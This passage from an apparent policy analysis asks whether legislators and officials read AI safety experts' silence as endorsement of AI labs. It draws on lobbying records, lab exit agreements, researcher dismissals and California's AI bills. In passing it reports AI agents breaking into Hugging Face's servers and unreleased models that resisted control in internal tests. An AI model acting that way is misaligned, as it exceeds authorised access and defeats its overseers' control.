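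About 10% of offices were considering a leading role in legislation, and Orpheus counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help. Staffers often asked for a draft bill, and seemed to take visitors who had one more seriously. This fits Hall and Miler's account of lobbying, in which sympathetic legislators act once somebody has done the work for them.

Offices still lacked basic facts two years later. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who met with offices in December 2024 and found at least five, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Staffers who thought the law protected lab employees would have overestimated how likely those employees were to speak up, and so would have taken too much reassurance from their silence.

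By 2026 AI was hard for Congress to avoid, but many staffers were still starting from scratch. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that staffers come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given no other direction. These offices had decided to act before they knew what to do, so a lack of complaints from the AI safety community can't have guided them.

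Advocates have reached more offices since 2023. ControlAI says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) put the number of congressional offices it had reached by March 2026 at over 90, about a sixth of the total. The rest may have heard from different groups or from none.

### Ministers and European officials

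Ministers hear far more from industry than from anyone else. Lgonza and the co-author went through the UK government's published records from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 and found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314 of them. Industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department's ministers, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry. ControlAI had none with that department and about one across the government.

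The European Commission's meetings were similarly weighted toward industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings between senior Commission officials and outside groups about AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

A minister with a diary like this might mistake industry's confidence for general agreement, as the staffers surveyed by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues seem to have done with their constituents, or might simply never think about safety experts. We can't tell which from the counts. They also leave out informal contacts and meetings with ministers' special advisers, and many of the industry meetings may have been about investment or data centres. British ministers who have few outside meetings may still get expert advice, because their own department includes the AI Security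 Institute, which tests advanced models.

The head of a French AI safety think tank, who briefs ministers' offices and international bodies, wrote in 2026 that most people who organise AI summits or staff the Commission have never had a conversation about catastrophic risk. Those who have heard arguments about it may dismiss them for reasons unrelated to the safety community's silence. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, reported after the 2026 summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles find talk of very powerful AI slightly discrediting because they associate it with American ambitions.

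The think tank's head also describes an unspoken belief in these meetings that the people building AI must know how to make it safe. This is closer to the endorsement reading than anything García Martínez or Orpheus reports, since "the people building it" presumably include the labs' own safety staff. An official who believes this credits those staff with a confidence many of them lack. But this is one advocate's impression of what officials assume, and officials could have got the same idea from a general faith in engineers. When Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find long-hidden flaws in widely used software, officials asked the same advocate whether this was just hype.

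### How far to trust the advocates

These witnesses are less independent than they look. Leahy now directs ControlAI's work in the United States, and García Martínez works for the group in Britain. Both lgonza and the co-author declared a conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on their draft. All of them believe that politicians will act once people speak to them frankly, so they may be more likely to remember the meetings that support this belief.

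That bias makes it notable that García Martínez doesn't report officials mistaking silence for approval. She wrote her first article partly to prepare other campaigners for the objections they would meet, and such a report would have supported ControlAI's call for people to speak openly about extinction. By the reasoning about speaking rates, her omission is modest evidence that few parliamentarians told her that safety experts seemed happy with the labs.

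It is only modest because she begins her meetings with a list of famous experts who are worried. A parliamentarian who had assumed those experts were content could drop the assumption without mentioning it. Enke's participants similarly made fewer mistakes after a reminder that some numbers were missing. None of these advocates describes asking officials what they thought experts believed before briefing them.

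Politeness could also keep officials from revealing that they read silence as approval. Orpheus notes that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and won't tell them they have wasted everyone's time, so a staffer who thinks the serious experts disagree with the visitor might not say so either. Investors and business peers have less need to be tactful, which is another reason to wonder how many of the people who contradicted Leahy and Gabe were politicians.

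The officials who agreed to meet aren't typical either. García Martínez first approached parliamentarians with a known interest in AI and only later wrote to others without an introduction. People who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI are probably more curious about it than their colleagues, so the average parliamentarian may know even less than those she met. But officials who believe that experts have already approved of the labs have little reason to accept such a meeting, so the briefings may have missed almost all of them.

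Because Soares and the others withhold names, nobody can ask the officials what they meant. A remark such as "the labs aren't asking to be stopped" could express doubt, approval or curiosity, depending on the tone and on what came next. The accounts are also becoming outdated quickly. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that statements by Anthropic insiders had alarmed members that September, so an office that knew nothing in 2025 may know much more now.

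### Officials in their own words

No official or former staffer appears to have said publicly that they took safety experts' silence as approval. They would have little reason to say so, since it would mean admitting a mistake. Their comments about experts suggest other conclusions.

Senator Bernie Sanders paid close attention to lab staff and took them for critics. In a letter of 10 August 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Sanders (2026) wrote that the companies' own top scientists had called for "a pause button" and shared his alarm, and he demanded that the companies stop developing AI. The scientists had made a weaker request, for tools to pace development. Sanders thus read more opposition into their statement than it contained, which is the reverse of mistaking silence for approval. However, he was responding to a statement and already wanted to restrain the companies,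 so his letter is weak evidence of how a less committed senator would interpret silence.

Other members talk mainly about what AI will do to their constituents. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a House roundtable with AI executives and academics. Min said there that he feared "a revolution" if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects on people's districts. His fear doesn't depend on what safety experts think of any lab.

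Serena Booth is a computer scientist who advised Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee. Her *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate* outlines a talk about the agencies that regulate AI in finance, the older laws that already apply to it and the gaps Congress should fill. She explains, for example, that a lender must give reasons for refusing a loan even if an AI system helped make the decision, and that the agency overseeing mortgages can't examine the technology companies its lenders rely on. She doesn't discuss how staff interpret experts' silence, and the subject might not have come up in such a job. Much of what a Senate office calls AI policy concerns loans and consumer protection, and an aide would have no reason to expect people who worry about catastrophe to object to policy on those subjects.

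## How much public objection there is, and what holds it back

Safety experts often criticise AI labs, so it is misleading to call the community silent. But officials are much more likely to see general warnings about the speed of AI development, which reach national news outlets and Congress, than objections to a particular framework, release or lobbying position. Those objections often appear only on specialist forums, where few officials would see them.

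### Warnings that reach officials

The most visible recent warning came from lab employees in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter about slowing automated AI development. Fortune covered it the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). That same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios. Any official who followed AI would almost certainly have heard about the letter.

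But the letter doesn't accuse any lab of wrongdoing. The signatories explain that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. A few went further in personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

Signing the letter was unusually safe, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to the blogger Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous on 28 July, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list. They may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers rather than from their managers. Still, even fewer people would presumably put their names to a complaint about their own company than to a letter that Anthropic's chief executive signed.

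### Criticism of particular labs

Some outside groups grade the labs. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+, the best overall grade of any company, and gave no company more than a D for existential safety planning. The experts meant these grades as criticism, but Anthropic could truthfully tell a staffer that independent experts had ranked it first.

The most specific objections tend to appear on forums such as LessWrong, where AI safety researchers argue with one another. For example, one list of requests there included the complaint that Anthropic had promised a program to reward people who report flaws in its models, but still had no such program more than a year later. This is a public objection to a lab's conduct on a safety commitment, the kind that the community is said not to make. But few staffers would find it among thousands of posts, so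 most officials would still see little public objection.

Objections to Anthropic's draft federal bill spread further in October 2026, perhaps because Politico had already reported on the draft. Forum critics of a safety framework rarely have such news coverage to draw attention to their objections.

### Whether Anthropic gets an easier time

Several critics think the community is too gentle with Anthropic. Its founders had left OpenAI after a dispute, and they started the company in 2021 with a promise to put safety first. Prominent community members encouraged engineers to apply, and billionaires allied with the community invested. People still move between the community and the company. Joe Carlsmith, for instance, left Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. A 2026 forum essay argued that researchers are too lenient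 with the labs in general, partly because they know people there and consider them well-meaning.

In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of talking about alignment in public but differing little from OpenAI's lobbyists on existential risk when he meets government officials. As proof, Samin only invited readers to ask the officials. If the accusation is right, experts who judge Anthropic by its public statements don't know there is anything to object to.

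Anthropic also attracts some of the longest and most detailed criticism. In a later post, Samin accused its leaders of breaking promises not to push the frontier of AI capabilities and of lobbying to weaken safety bills in California and New York. One reader, who held OpenAI shares, replied that the post was written to lower trust in Anthropic. The reader wanted Samin to compare Anthropic with other labs or with some clear standard, and to consider that leaders sometimes change their minds, but admitted that demanding this much care makes criticism harder.

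Anthropic may also deserve some of the leniency. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda bet that Anthropic, his former employer, would push for more of the policies he supports than any other lab. Another participant replied that any such difference was tiny.

Nobody appears to have counted the public criticisms of each lab, and a raw count wouldn't be a fair comparison. Experts may criticize Anthropic more than Meta because they expected more of Anthropic. A fair comparison would have to account for how much each lab had done wrong.

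Uneven criticism could mislead an official even if experts speak up often. Suppose an expert would voice 80% of their objections to Meta but only 30% of their objections to Anthropic, where several of their friends work. If an official starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the expert objects to a company's framework, the expert's silence should raise the official's confidence that there is no objection to 83% for Meta but only 59% for Anthropic. An official who has often heard this expert criticize Meta will be tempted to use the higher number for both companies.

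### What departing employees sign

Until 2024, OpenAI used an exit agreement to keep many former employees quiet. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Willison, had seen the agreement and wrote that it forbade them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose equity they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars.

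After Piper's report, OpenAI said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and release former employees from it, unless the obligation was mutual. But in June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A former employee bound only by confidentiality can tell a senator that a lab's safety tests are poor, but may not be able to explain how they know.

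Anthropic had used secret agreements too. Nanda disclosed in 2024 that he had signed one for a cash payment when he left the company in 2022, after six months there. Each side promised not to make any "disparaging or untrue remark" about the other and to keep the agreement's existence confidential. Nanda wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and hadn't seriously considered refusing. Anthropic released him when he asked, and said it would stop using concealed agreements of this kind.

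These agreements were themselves secret, so an official who noticed in 2023 that former employees weren't criticising either company had no way of knowing that some of them had promised not to, and couldn't make allowances for it.

### Subpoenas and dismissals

Outside critics have also faced pressure. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Encode's Nathan Calvin wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home, and that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had backed Musk in the case and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics.

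Encode kept speaking out after the subpoena. Calvin publicised it, and a year later he was among the angriest critics of Anthropic's draft bill. But groups that kept speaking out are easier to find than any that were deterred. If a small nonprofit never criticised OpenAI because it decided it couldn't afford a lawyer, that decision would leave no trace.

In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

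Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with people at other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

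OpenAI's evidence isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking out, because colleagues who don't know exactly what got the three fired can't be sure of avoiding it themselves. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the researchers' concern that the company's communications had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". The researchers were no longer at the company by then and had an interest in portraying the dismissals as harmful, but they had worked with these colleagues until a few days earlier.

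### Permission to speak

Most lab employees will never be fired over a public statement. A more common constraint is that they need the company's permission to talk to the media. In his 2025 exchange with Nate Soares, Nanda said he thinks large companies, in AI and elsewhere, let employees give on-the-record interviews as long as the company trusts them not to say anything that would produce a damaging headline. He also said that communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast before it comes out, and that hosts usually agree because they want to interview other employees later.

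Nanda thought that someone who breaks these expectations probably won't lose their job, but may lose permission to do interviews. Repeatedly appearing on prominent podcasts against instructions might get them fired. Employees who want to say something alarming can soften it with jargon, such as "self-exfiltration" for an AI escaping from a data centre, but a legislator might then not realise it was a warning.

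Nanda acknowledged that this could mislead people, such as someone who took his podcast interview as his complete opinion. He said listeners should assume that anyone who represents a large company in public isn't fully speaking their mind. He considered the risk of misleading people acceptable. Soares replied that if a lab stopped its researchers from casually calling the situation crazy, it would be using them to make itself look safe.

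Nanda was describing his general impression of big companies, not a written policy. He pointed out that few safety researchers do media work, but those few are the ones officials are most likely to have heard of. Less formal checks can affect the rest. Carlsmith showed Anthropic's communications staff a personal essay about joining the company before publishing it, though he said he was speaking only for himself. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, even during a period when leaving OpenAI wouldn't have mattered much to them. Other lab employees told friends that they would lose face with their colleagues if they publicly backed an international agreement to stop the race.

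### What whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws cover only a small share of objections. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. It protects only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company, not to journalists or nonprofit evaluators such as METR.

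British law limited what Anthropic could ask of Nanda. His agreement exempted disclosures protected by the Employment Rights Act 1996 and reports of crimes or regulatory breaches. He could have reported a crime, but he could not have publicly called the company's safety framework inadequate.

These laws therefore make regulators more likely to hear about a serious danger, but do little to encourage criticism that a legislative staffer would find in a news search. An employee could use every available protection and still appear silent to Congress.

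### Reasons that involve no pressure

Experts also stay quiet because they have little to complain about. After Anthropic released him from his agreement, Nanda wrote that he was broadly a fan of the company and had recommended safety jobs there to friends. His main criticisms were that it seemed too willing to advance AI capabilities and hadn't clearly explained its position on this in public. An official who had known about the agreement might have imagined much worse criticisms.

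People can also fear AI and sincerely oppose the policy that others want them to support. In the 2025 discussion, one OpenAI employee called dangerous superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought there was only a tiny chance that it would kill or disempower people in the next few decades. They opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits and let computing power build up for a sudden leap once it ended. Another participant had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause but later considered the call premature, because calling for one too early may use up political will needed later. Nanda thought governments were very unlikely to adopt a ban or to implement it well.

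Other researchers disagree with their employer but think they can achieve more in private. Nanda expected that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the lab. He thought senior managers might come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them. He favored circulating a memo or arguing in internal channels instead. An Anthropic employee who called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" regularly said so at work and found that it did them little social harm, but didn't expect the same at other labs.

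The former employee who remembered being afraid had once agreed with Nanda but no longer did. This person thought that people inside institutions mostly copy what others around them seem willing to say, so those who try to exert influence quietly may strengthen the taboo.

Finally, some researchers leave policy questions to the lab's policy team. Nanda was somewhat sad that Anthropic's leaders had said it was too early to regulate AI, but added that policy was "not at all my area of expertise". One person who replied to him worried that many technical researchers hear something disappointing about the company's lobbying, decide that policy is complicated and return to their work. The community had once counted on these researchers to quit or raise the alarm if Anthropic went badly wrong, but they can't do so if they aren't following what it does. Another respondent had heard from people at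 leading AI policy groups that Anthropic's policy work was mostly unhelpful, while its own staff kept trusting the policy team, though this is hearsay.

Silence is an especially unreliable sign of endorsement when the issue is a bill, because researchers may be deferring to the labs. If a famous researcher says nothing because they trust a lab's lobbyists, a senator who takes that silence as independent support for the lab's position is counting the lab's opinion twice.

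### What lab employees say in private

Reporting in November 2026 made clearer how far private opinion inside the labs could differ from public statements. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

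OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The company also said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Some of this worry was already public. In September Hubinger had warned that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and Altman had praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. An official could therefore have known that people at the top of both labs were worried about the pace of AI, but couldn't easily have known that employees doubted whether particular models, already running inside their own companies, should ever be released. An official might take staff silence about that kind of decision as approval.

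Mills doesn't say what share of employees hold these views, and people who contact a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues. The models also improved a lot after July, when so many lab employees asked only for tools to slow development, so the sources may have become more worried since then. The report therefore can't show how many signatories had been holding back a stronger opinion. It does show that people were still willing to talk anonymously after OpenAI's dismissals.

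### What an official could find out

An official can learn about some of these reasons from public sources. The dismissals and subpoenas made the news, and anyone can read SB 53. An official can also easily check whether a podcast guest works for a lab and, if so, treat the interview with the caution Nanda recommends. Former employees are harder to judge, because a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from saying what they can't discuss.

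Reasons for silence that don't involve pressure are much harder to see from outside. A staffer searching the news can't tell whether a quiet researcher agrees with a lab, is privately trying to change its position or has decided to trust its policy team. Researchers may not know how many of their colleagues are quiet for each reason, so even a well-connected official couldn't reliably estimate what share of those with objections voice them publicly. An official who follows the news will read about dismissals and subpoenas but hardly ever about a researcher who never looked into a bill, and may therefore attribute too much of the silence to fear.

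## What official documents on AI frameworks and bills cite

Officials who can't tell why experts are quiet may still use the silence to justify a decision. If they often did, some would presumably write something like "no safety expert has objected". California's legislature passed bills on catastrophic AI risk in 2024 and 2025. In writing about one or both bills, committee staff, members of Congress and the governor cited experts' warnings, disagreements among experts, a lack of scientific evidence and the labs' own promises. The Assembly privacy committee's analyses of the two bills, two letters from members of Congress and the governor's veto message contain no argument from experts' silence.

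### How safety frameworks became law

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and the British government asked leading labs for their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit that November. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publish safety frameworks. Two months later, Anthropic (2024) cited this commitment in a letter about SB 1047, the California bill that would have made safety plans compulsory. The company called the plans in the bill "broadly similar in spirit" to its own policy and to those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The governor vetoed SB 1047, but a year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar provision.

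State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. In a press release on SB 53, his office praised several developers for "industry-leading safety practices" and said the bill would turn their voluntary commitments into law. The office didn't attribute this praise to safety experts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had been more guarded about SB 1047, writing that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". Committee staff used this to argue that the bill wouldn't burden the labs much, not that the labs were already safe.

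If a legislator in 2025 believed that safety experts approved of the labs' frameworks, it would be very hard to show that silence had produced this belief, because so many experts had spoken. Some had praised RSPs in 2023, which was part of what Leahy and Gabe complained about. In 2025, SB 53 had the support of Redwood Research, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and two groups that monitor the labs, AI Lab Watch and the Midas Project. Encode co-sponsored the bill, and Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, was "incredibly proud" of the result, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

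These groups may have supported the bill because they thought frameworks were of little use unless the state could enforce them. A legislator could easily take their support for the law as approval of the company policies behind it. Some critics of RSPs had warned that campaigning to make them law could lead policymakers to think companies were already dealing with safety. Policymakers would then be misunderstanding something experts had said, and publishing more statements might not prevent that.

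To isolate the effect of silence, a researcher would need changes to frameworks that experts neither praised nor criticised. SB 53 should make these easier to find. Since January 2026, it has required large developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Researchers could list these changes, record which ones drew public criticism, and compare what officials later wrote about them. If officials described the uncriticised changes as acceptable to experts, that would be documentary evidence that they read silence as approval. If officials wrote nothing about those changes, they may not have noticed them.

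International documents have the same problem, because governments built on what companies had already promised. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, cites former White House adviser Ben Buchanan, who said the G7's code of conduct for AI developers drew heavily on commitments labs had made to the Biden administration. By June 2025, the G7's leaders had issued a statement on AI without the word "safety". Kraus attributes the change to the Trump administration, competition with China, industry lobbying and growing evidence that AI is profitable. If Kraus is right, officials could lose interest in safety even while experts were warning them about it.

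### Who appears on a list of supporters

Organisations in California formally support or oppose a bill by sending position letters, usually to the chair of the committee that will hear it. Committee staff then prepare an analysis for the members, in which they quote some of the letters and list who took each side. For SB 1047, staff listed organisations under support, support if amended, opposition and oppose unless amended, with no entry for those that hadn't written.

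Lists of a bill's supporters and opponents aren't surveys of experts. SB 1047's registered opponents in June 2024 included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. Its 39 supporters included safety researchers, but also investors, a labour union and a marketing firm. SB 53's list of supporters has 56 entries, three of which are versions of Encode's name. None of these lists marks which names belong to the AI safety community.

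Missing groups are even harder to notice. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, but it is not listed as supporting or opposing SB 53 in the analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published 15 months later. More than 25 of SB 1047's other listed supporters are missing too. They may have disliked the weaker bill, been busy, or seen no need to write because it was likely to pass. The staff didn't comment on their absence, though they quoted a book by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. This is consistent with officials not noticing expert silence, but an analysis organised around letters also has no obvious place to mention it.

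The same document comes closest to a rule that silence means approval. Since the committee's previous vote on SB 53, legislators had dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The latest amendments dated from 5 September, six days before the hearing, and staff warned that some advocates "may not have had time to update their positions". But earlier supporters stayed on the list of supporters, so a group that had backed the stronger bill and said nothing since would appear to support the weaker one.

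Staff can hardly delete every supporter whenever a bill changes, and the same practice applies to opponents. The warning also shows that staff on at least one committee understood why a group's recent silence might mean nothing. Suppose a member thought there was a 20% chance that a listed supporter disliked the changes, and that only a quarter of groups that disliked them could send a new letter in six days. Hearing nothing should lower the member's estimate only from 20% to 16%.

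California's legislature also has a formal procedure for uncontested bills, the consent calendar, where bills pass without debate. A committee can recommend a bill for it if the members vote unanimously and nobody at the hearing opposes the final version. This resembles Goldberg's examples of organisations in which a proposal passes if nobody objects, but the members don't have to believe that absent experts like the bill. The procedure makes the no-alarm reading routine, much as the members of Congress Kingdon described went along with votes that nobody contested. It didn't apply to SB 1047 or SB 53, because business groups opposed both.

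### SB 1047: plenty of experts to quote

The staff analysis of SB 1047 opens with a warning from current and former AI company employees that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. It then quotes the 2023 letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful systems, and that year's statement on the risk of extinction. It names Bengio, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the statement's signatories. It also notes that the legislature had endorsed a set of principles for AI development drawn up at a 2017 meeting of researchers in Asilomar, California.

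These staff had clearly noticed the experts and took them to be alarmed. However, the pause letter asked labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, while SB 1047 would have let them continue after taking precautions. The staff cited the letter to show that regulation was urgent, without discussing whether its signatories would find the bill too weak. Officials may therefore use experts' calls for drastic measures to support milder ones.

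Anthropic wasn't listed as a supporter or an opponent in June. In its July letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, it called itself "an AI safety and research company" and took the position "support if amended". It wanted the state to let companies decide what their safety plans contained and to hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all of its proposed changes, and said it might or might not if they made only some.

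A safety group was sponsoring the bill, and FAR.AI and Redwood Research were among its supporters. An official who mistook Anthropic's position for the safety community's would have concluded that safety experts had serious doubts about it. Wiener doesn't seem to have made this mistake. After accepting some of the amendments, he said he had addressed the concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry", according to *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024). He evidently counted Anthropic as one of the companies the bill would regulate.

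On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it wasn't certain. CalMatters (2024), a California politics news organisation, simply counted the company among the bill's supporters. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter the same day, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI. Two leading labs disagreed, so an official couldn't have treated "the labs" as a single source of expert opinion, let alone as spokesmen for the safety community.

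Opponents of the bill also had experts to quote. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, publicised a critical article by a well-known computer scientist and a letter from AI researchers at nine universities or campuses. It also relied on companies' promises. Its *Floor Alert* (2024), which urged Assembly members to vote no, noted that many of the chamber's members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI safety. Because some experts had openly agreed with the chamber, it had little reason to claim that silent ones did too.

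Two letters from Congress come closer to an argument from silence. In one, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, then the committee's senior Democrat, told Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Lofgren knew that people were alarmed but thought they lacked proof, although her words could be read as saying that no one was alarmed. She contrasted their "hypothetical" risks with discrimination and misinformation, which were already doing harm. Without new evidence, more public objections from the same experts might not have changed her mind.

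Twelve days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) urged the Assembly's speaker not to let the bill pass, and wrote that there was "significant disagreement within the AI safety field" about its scope and definitions. One of the six readings of silence is also that experts are divided, but Lofgren and Eshoo based their claim on published papers. They also cited testimony from Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the bill's underlying assumptions. Many people worried about extinction wouldn't count her as part of their community, so officials may define the "safety field" much more broadly than the researchers who hope to influence them do.

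Lofgren and Eshoo relied heavily on the committee's scientists and engineers, who talked regularly to academics, civil society groups, companies, open-source developers and investors. Most offices have no comparable staff, so the five-page letter shows how unusually well-informed members reason. Staffers who never write about AI in such detail are probably the most likely to rely on the AI safety community's silence.

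### The governor's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in risky settings, and he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI could do. He named no lab or safety group. The experts he mentioned were at the federal AI Safety Institute and in state agencies.

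At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Governor Newsom to approve the bill, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Three weeks later, he vetoed it without mentioning them. This weakens any conclusion drawn from what official documents leave out, because a governor who can veto a bill without acknowledging such a letter could also be influenced by someone's silence without writing it down.

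Newsom then asked "the world's leading experts on GenAI" to help design workable rules, according to the California Governor's Office (2024). The group's leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had vocally opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). Officials who can appoint advisers don't have to infer what experts think, but they may hear mainly from experts whose views they already like.

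The veto also drew public objections. A line-by-line reply on the blog thezvi pointed out that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it, which was close to what SB 53 would require a year later.

### SB 53 and the report that everyone quoted

Newsom's working group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener then changed SB 53 to "more closely align" with it, according to Tech Policy Press. When Newsom signed the bill in September, the California Governor's Office (2025) cited the report and called its authors "world-leading AI academics and experts". Officials here cited expert support that a named group had given in writing.

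Both sides of the debate used the report. Anthropic argued that SB 53 put the group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice. CalChamber and two other trade associations quoted the report's warning against rules based on developer size, because small companies can also build risky models. Officials have good reason to prefer written reports as sources when they write for the public. They can show an opponent the page they relied on, whereas anyone can challenge a claim about silent experts by finding one who objects.

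Committee staff listed Anthropic separately from the safety community when they described SB 53's supporters as civil society, labour, "AI safety groups, and Anthropic, a frontier model developer". But the only letter they quoted in favour of the bill was Anthropic's. For SB 1047, they had quoted the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and a coalition that included the Future Society. A member who read only the arguments for SB 53 would have seen Anthropic's reasons for supporting it but none of the safety groups'. The staff may have chosen Anthropic's letter because a company asking to be regulated is more surprising than an advocacy group asking for regulation.

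Several of the changes that Anthropic had requested in 2024 also appeared in SB 53:

| Issue | SB 1047 in June 2024 | Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 53 in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the safety plan | Must give reasonable assurance against critical harm | Company decides | Must cover listed topics, but the state sets no particular standards |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger |
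| New state body for the most advanced models | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No | No |

The table doesn't show that Anthropic caused these changes. Newsom had demanded a different approach, and staff wrote that legislators had narrowed SB 53 to address its opponents' concerns. The table also doesn't show that anyone thought Anthropic spoke for safety experts. A lab can get what it wants from legislators simply because it is a large company that knows the subject and writes detailed letters.

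The staff treated missing information from a company as a reason for concern, as the disclosure models recommend. They quoted the working group's comparison with the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about lung cancer. They also warned that labs' reports on their AI models varied so much in detail that some models could falsely appear safer than others. They drew no conclusion from a lack of criticism from experts.

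California's next AI law, SB 813, followed a similar pattern. Newsom signed it in 2026, and it sets up independent assessments of AI systems' safety risks. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, justified it with new evidence of danger that had emerged "just this week". He was responding to an alarm, but a politician celebrating a new safety law would be unlikely to say that experts had been content without it.

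### New York and the fight over state laws

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, but the version the state legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The California staff compared the two bills provision by provision but didn't mention who supported the New York one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that December.

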